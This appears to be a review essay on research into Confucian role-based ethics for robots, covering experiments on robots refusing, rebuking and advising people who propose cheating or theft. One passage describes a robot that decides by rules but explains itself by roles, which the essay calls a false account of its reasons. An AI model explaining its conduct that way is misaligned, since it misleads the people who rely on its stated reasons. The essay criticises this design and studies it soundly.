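Williams and colleagues sketch how a robot could store this knowledge. A norm has the form *R* ∧ *C* ⇒ *A*, where *R* is a set of people in their roles, *C* is a set of conditions and *A* is an action that suits the roles. For example, if X is a police officer on duty and Y is a driver who is speeding, X can give Y a ticket. The robot can also infer relationships from facts, such as that X is Y's teacher if X teaches a course and Y is enrolled in it. The robot may be wrong about any of this, so each part of a norm carries a lower and an upper probability. A robot that has met Sean only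 twice might put the probability that he is its friend between 0.3 and 0.8.

Designers also have to choose which relationships a robot can have. Confucians traditionally recognise five: ruler and minister, father and son, husband and wife, older and younger, and friends. Williams and colleagues think only friendship clearly applies to robots, so they propose a new list of owner and owned, supervisor and subordinate, expert and novice, teammates, and friends.

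The robot still needs a way to determine what a good friend does. Williams and colleagues let designers settle that with a utilitarian calculation or ordinary moral rules. In the wallet case, the designers would presumably use a rule against stealing, so the role-based reply depends on a prohibition it doesn't mention. The reply also gives a narrower reason for refusing. If the wallet belonged to a stranger, the robot could not appeal to friendship with the owner, although taking it would be just as wrong. *Toward Hybrid Relational-Normative Models of Robot Cognition* proposes using both roles and norms in a robot's moral reasoning, which seems more sensible than relying on roles alone.

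Roles may still be well suited to refusals. Zhu, Williams and Wen (2021), in *Role-based Morality, Ethical Pluralism, and Morally Capable Robots*, discuss Daniel Bell's view that roles cannot fully determine what we ought to do, because their duties change over time and one person's roles can conflict. He thinks roles are more helpful for working out what we cannot do. A robot that refuses to take Sean's wallet needs roles only to rule out an action, whereas Liu's role rule has to guide everything the robot does.

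A robot can also talk about roles without reasoning about them. Williams and colleagues point out that its programmers could have it decide by general rules and explain itself by roles, if that combination worked best. They accept that this would make the robot less transparent. The loss of transparency seems serious, because a robot that refused under a rule against theft and then said it was protecting Sean would give a false account of its reasons. Liu wants a robot to justify its actions by the principles it acts on, which this robot would fail to do.

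Williams and colleagues are also sceptical about programming Liu's three rules into a robot. They think short lists of universal principles, such as Asimov's laws, are too ambiguous and hard to compute, and they doubt her rules would do better. They would instead turn the rules into questions for designers, such as whether the robot's behaviour encourages people to grow morally. A robot could meet these criteria without being programmed with any of Liu's rules, so the group's work draws on her proposal but does not implement it.

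### A robot instructor asked to help someone cheat

In their first comparison, Wen, Jackson and colleagues studied how people perceive a robot that rejects an improper command. The robot played an instructor, and someone asked it for help with cheating. The researchers varied whether its reply appealed to a norm or a role, and whether it was a question, a refusal or a rebuke. The norm-based question was "Wouldn't that be cheating?" and the role-based question was "Would a good instructor do that?"

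Zhu and colleagues report that the role-based replies led people to see the robot as better at fulfilling its role. This result is modest because a robot that talks about good instructors reminds people that it is supposed to be one. The two kinds of reply were equally good at promoting trust and conveying the robot's ethical reasoning. But Wen and colleagues found that the role-based replies might be less effective at encouraging some forms of mindfulness and self-reflection.

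Norm-based language did better than role-based language, which is awkward for the Confucian argument. A role-based reply mentions the wrong only indirectly, so the listener has to work out why a good instructor would refuse, and the researchers expected this effort to make people reflect. Williams and colleagues suggest that norm-based language did better because it provokes a stronger and more immediate emotional reaction. Zhu and colleagues also think that culture, context or the short time involved may have hidden the expected effects. They describe all these results as preliminary and don't report the number of participants.

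Another possible explanation is that "Would a good instructor do that?" is about the robot's role, so a student who hears it has little reason to think about his own. Zhu and colleagues mention a different question, "Would you be a good friend if you did that?", which directs attention to the person who made the request. If the aim is to improve the human partner, this seems the better kind of reply to test.

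### Should a robot blame people?

A robot can unintentionally influence people's moral judgments. Williams and colleagues cite experiments in which robots responded to unethical commands by asking for clarification. For example, a robot told to smash a laptop might ask which one. People wrongly inferred that the robot would obey, and they afterwards rated the action as more permissible.

Zhu, Williams, Jackson and Wen (2020) used such findings to argue that robots should be able to rebuke people. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

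1. A robot's response to wrongdoing can strengthen or weaken the norms of the people around it.
2. A robot that stays polite when someone proposes a wrong may therefore do harm.
3. In Confucian ethics, a good friend objects to a friend's wrongdoing and so helps him reflect and become more virtuous.
4. A robot that is properly part of human society must therefore be willing to object, including with rebukes that blame the person, even if this is impolite.

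They add that the ability to rebuke should be one criterion for judging whether a machine is an artificial moral agent.

The case for objecting is much stronger than the case for blaming. A robot that says "I won't do that, because it would be stealing" has already made its disapproval clear, so it does not need to call anyone a thief. Blame might still be useful if it made people take the objection more seriously, but that would need separate evidence. Some passages in the *Analects* also support a gentler approach. In 4.18 Confucius advises children to remonstrate gently with their parents, and in 4.26 a disciple warns that constant criticism drives friends away.

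According to *Hidden Complexities in the Computational Modeling of Proportionality* (2022), Jackson, Wen and Williams found in 2019 that people view a robot less favourably when the harshness of its response does not match the seriousness of the wrong. A robot could be too mild, calmly asking whether an assault is a good idea, or too harsh, denouncing someone for taking a colleague's pen. To rebuke people well, robots therefore need some measure of how wrong a request is. But a rebuke that makes a robot unpopular may still be right, and people could like a response for bad reasons. *I Need Your Advice... Human Perceptions of Robot Moral Advising Behaviors* (Starr, Malle and Williams, 2021) mentions evidence that people may prefer certain moral language from robots partly because it reinforces gender stereotypes.

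Williams and colleagues suggest that people who share the value behind a robot's correction may see it as a benefit, while those who think the correction comes from the robot's designer or distributor may resent it. A robot's blame may also mean little to people who doubt that it has agency or feelings.

In *Robots, Rebukes, and Relationships*, Alexis Elder examines the case for robots that rebuke people. She points out that English-speaking philosophers and psychologists often regard shame as destructive, while Confucians associate it with moral development. This difference matters because Williams and colleagues want designers to ask whether a robot cultivates "the heart of shame" in its users. A rebuke might help someone who has learned to treat shame as a reason to improve, but make someone else defensive. An experiment in one country therefore could not settle whether robots should rebuke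 people in general.

The proposed criterion for moral agency is the weakest part of the argument. A car park barrier could play a recorded reprimand to every driver who had not paid, but nobody would call it a moral agent. A test of moral agency would have to examine a machine's judgment as well as its speech, to establish whether it rebukes the right people for the right things.

### Advice to people tempted to cheat

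In *Robots as Moral Advisors*, Kim, Wen and colleagues (2021) studied advice given before anyone had done wrong. Participants could earn extra money by cheating. Before they chose, a robot encouraged them to be honest with a message based on deontology (the ethics of duties and rules), virtue ethics or Confucian role ethics. The researchers then recorded whether participants made honest choices, which is a better measure of the robot's influence than asking what they thought of it.

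Overall, the robot's advice did not discourage dishonesty. There was preliminary evidence that the deontological message worked better than the other two, which does not support the idea that appeals to roles are especially persuasive. But if the advice made little difference, ranking the three messages is not very informative.

Kim and colleagues also considered four cultural orientations, which combine individualism or collectivism with an acceptance of hierarchy or a preference for equality. People who strongly wanted power and status through competition were more likely to choose dishonestly, especially after the message based on virtue ethics. A message about being a good person may mean little to someone who mainly wants to win. The pattern may also be due to chance, since four orientations and three messages make many combinations in which one could appear.

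A study of this kind needs some participants who receive no advice. Suppose 70% of people who hear a message about their role act honestly. The message had no effect if 70% would have been honest without it, and it reduced honesty if 80% would have been. Kim, Wen and colleagues (2024) made this comparison in later research on honesty and cheating, in which a robot either gave people moral advice before they chose or gave none.

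### Four experiments on careful work

The group's most detailed comparison of roles and norms concerns the duty of paid online workers to do their tasks attentively. *Comparing Strategies for Robot Communication of Role-Grounded Moral Norms* (Wen, Kim and colleagues, 2021) briefly reports four experiments. The full article, *Comparing Norm-Based and Role-Based Strategies for Robot Communication of Role-Grounded Moral Norms* (Wen, Kim and colleagues, 2023), analyses the same participants, so it is not a replication.

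The researchers recruited 367 Americans through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for money. They excluded 51 people who failed an attention check, finished implausibly fast or gave wildly wrong answers, which left 316. Each participant counted how often "a", "an" and "the" appeared in a passage about hatters or coopers from an 1847 book of trades, and then did the same for another passage. Between the two tasks, a video showed a small humanoid robot called NAO giving one of three messages:

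- The *control* message thanked people and told them to continue.
- The *norm-based* message also reminded them that they were obligated to provide good data if they accepted payment.
- The *role-based* message reminded them that they were paid research participants, and that a good one "helps researchers by providing high quality data".

Wen and colleagues predicted that both reminders would help and that the norm-based one would help more, because they expected appeals to roles to need more time. They measured mistakes and time spent. They also used a 21-item questionnaire to measure people's attitudes to careful paid work, the social pressure they felt to do it, and their intentions. Because filling it in might itself affect people, they varied its timing between the experiments.

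The table gives Bayes factors for three of the measures. A Bayes factor of 7 means that the data are seven times as likely if the type of message mattered as if it did not. By the convention the researchers used, a value above 3 is evidence for an effect, a value below one third is evidence against it, and anything in between is inconclusive.

| Experiment | Participants | Timing of the questionnaire | Change in mistakes | Change in time spent | Change in direct attitude |
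|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55 | At the start, and between the message and the second passage | 0.485 | 0.806 | 0.478 |
| 2 | 48 | At the start, and after the second passage | 0.303 | 0.541 | 3.081 |
| 3 | 108 | Only after the second passage | 0.110 | 0.195 | Not analysed |
| 4 | 105 | Only between the message and the second passage | 15.138 | 0.089 | Not analysed |

In Experiment 4, people who heard the role-based message became more accurate, and the others did not. In Experiment 2, people who heard it became more positive about attentive work, while the other two groups became more negative. In both experiments, appealing to roles worked better than appealing to norms, the opposite of what the researchers had predicted for such a short encounter.

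Wen and colleagues explain the results with a Confucian account of moral development, in which people observe, reflect and practise. The questionnaire repeatedly mentioned being paid to do a job, which in Experiment 4 may have made people reflect on the role the robot had just named and so work more carefully afterwards. In Experiment 2, people did the second task straight after the message, and practising the role may have improved their attitude to it.

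This is plausible, but the experiments were not designed to test it. People in Experiment 1 also answered the questionnaire between the message and the second passage, and the results gave slight evidence against an effect on mistakes. Wen and colleagues suggest that answering the questionnaire at the start had already made these participants careful, which left less room for improvement. That may be right, but the explanation relies on a different condition for each result, so it needs a new experiment to support it.

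The researchers made 16 main comparisons across all measures in the four experiments. Only two favoured an effect of the message, while eight gave evidence against one and six were inconclusive. Neither positive result appeared in more than one experiment. Wen and colleagues warn that some findings may be false positives and recommend confirming them in person. The article also reports 105 participants for Experiment 4, which produced the strongest result, but the three groups in that experiment add up to 108.

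Even if the effect had been reliable, it would have shown only that a reminder can improve attentiveness during a few minutes of counting words. It could not have shown that the reminder makes anyone a better person, which Confucians expect to take a lifetime of self-cultivation. Wen and colleagues quote *Analects* 9.19, where Confucius compares self-cultivation to building a mountain that remains unfinished if a single basket of earth is missing.

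Wen and colleagues chose attentive work for their experiments because many online workers value it themselves. But they recognise that companies could use persuasive robots to encourage overwork, and that governments could use them to promote unjust rules. A demanding employer could have a robot appeal to the role of a good employee. Workers might find this harder to resist than a direct order, because they would be encouraged to see the employer's interest as part of their own identity.

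### How people judge a robot's moral advice

Starr and colleagues studied people who watched a robot give advice, not people who received it, and did not compare role-based with norm-based wording. Their results are still relevant to Liu because the dilemma they used resembles her trolley cases.

In one experiment, 555 online participants read a story about a repairman in a coal mine. A train with failed brakes is about to kill four miners, and the repairman can divert it onto a side rail, where it will kill one. He asks his assistant for an opinion. The assistant is either a human or a robot, and recommends either diverting the train or leaving it alone. Participants then rated the assistant.

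| Adviser and advice | Blame (0–10) | Trust in ability (0–7) | Liking (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human, divert the train | 3.30 | 4.66 | 3.48 |
| Human, leave it alone | 3.39 | 4.19 | 3.20 |
| Robot, divert the train | 4.16 | 5.15 | 3.22 |
| Robot, leave it alone | 5.26 | 3.86 | 2.96 |

People blamed robots more than humans overall and trusted humans more on moral matters. But they trusted and liked both robot and human advisers more when the advice was to divert the train. They also rated the robot that recommended this highest for ability. The evidence was inconclusive on whether people blamed the robot more for recommending inaction than for recommending action.

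This counts against Liu's claim that we would want robots to choose inaction when both action and inaction would harm people. It is consistent with her verdict that a robot railway worker should pull the lever, since an assistant checking the rail controls has a similar role. Her verdict on the bystander is harder to defend by appealing to what people want. But Starr and colleagues did not include a bystander, so people might judge a robot with no job on the railway differently.

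The averages leave out many participants. Nearly 39% of those who read about a robot said it was not a proper target of blame, and the researchers excluded them. They excluded a further 18% of the whole sample for other objections, such as thinking that giving advice is not blameworthy, which left between 71 and 77 people in each of the four groups. These exclusions make sense in a study of how much people blame robots, but the results describe only people who were willing to blame one at all.

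Starr and colleagues also accept that the most trusted or popular advice may not be the most ethical. Their participants judged the advice before the repairman acted on it, and they might have felt differently once a particular miner was dead.

### Robots that choose their own replies

Researchers moved from written messages to a working system in 2022. In *Teacher, Teammate, Subordinate, Friend*, Wen, Han and Williams presented what they describe as the first computational approach to put relational roles at the centre of moral reasoning and communication. It combines these roles with the norms that most earlier systems used, and generates responses to people who violate them. This is closer to Liu's aim than a video with a fixed message, because the program must connect a situation with a role before it answers.

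A robot that appeals to roles still needs a way to determine which obligations each role carries. Zhu and colleagues suggest a hybrid design, which they illustrate with a woman called Tina who buys a companion robot. The robot arrives with some basic obligations, then refines or drops some of them as it learns about her goals, needs and habits. It could learn to leave her alone in the mornings, for example, if she preferred that. It would be dangerous if the robot could also unlearn a duty such as refusing to help her steal, so designers would need to decide which obligations it may change through experience.

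Language models can also produce a robot's replies. Researchers in human-robot interaction asked participants to judge how a hypothetical robot based on GPT-4, a model from 2023, responded to improper requests. GPT-4 was good at recognising the violations and suggesting that the robot should not comply, but worse at matching people's preferred wording and their sensitivity to context. Newer models may do better, but the result shows why decisions and wording need separate tests, since a robot can be right to refuse and still explain its refusal badly.

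The cheating and stolen wallet cases are too easy to serve as a test of Liu's rules, because a robot acting as a good instructor would refuse just as a robot following a rule against cheating would. Their decisions could differ when a role conflicts with a general duty, as when an interpreter robot's owner wants it to translate a lie. To test the rules, researchers would have to let the robot decide such cases itself, compare it with a robot that follows general prohibitions, and have people judge the decisions without knowing which robot made them.
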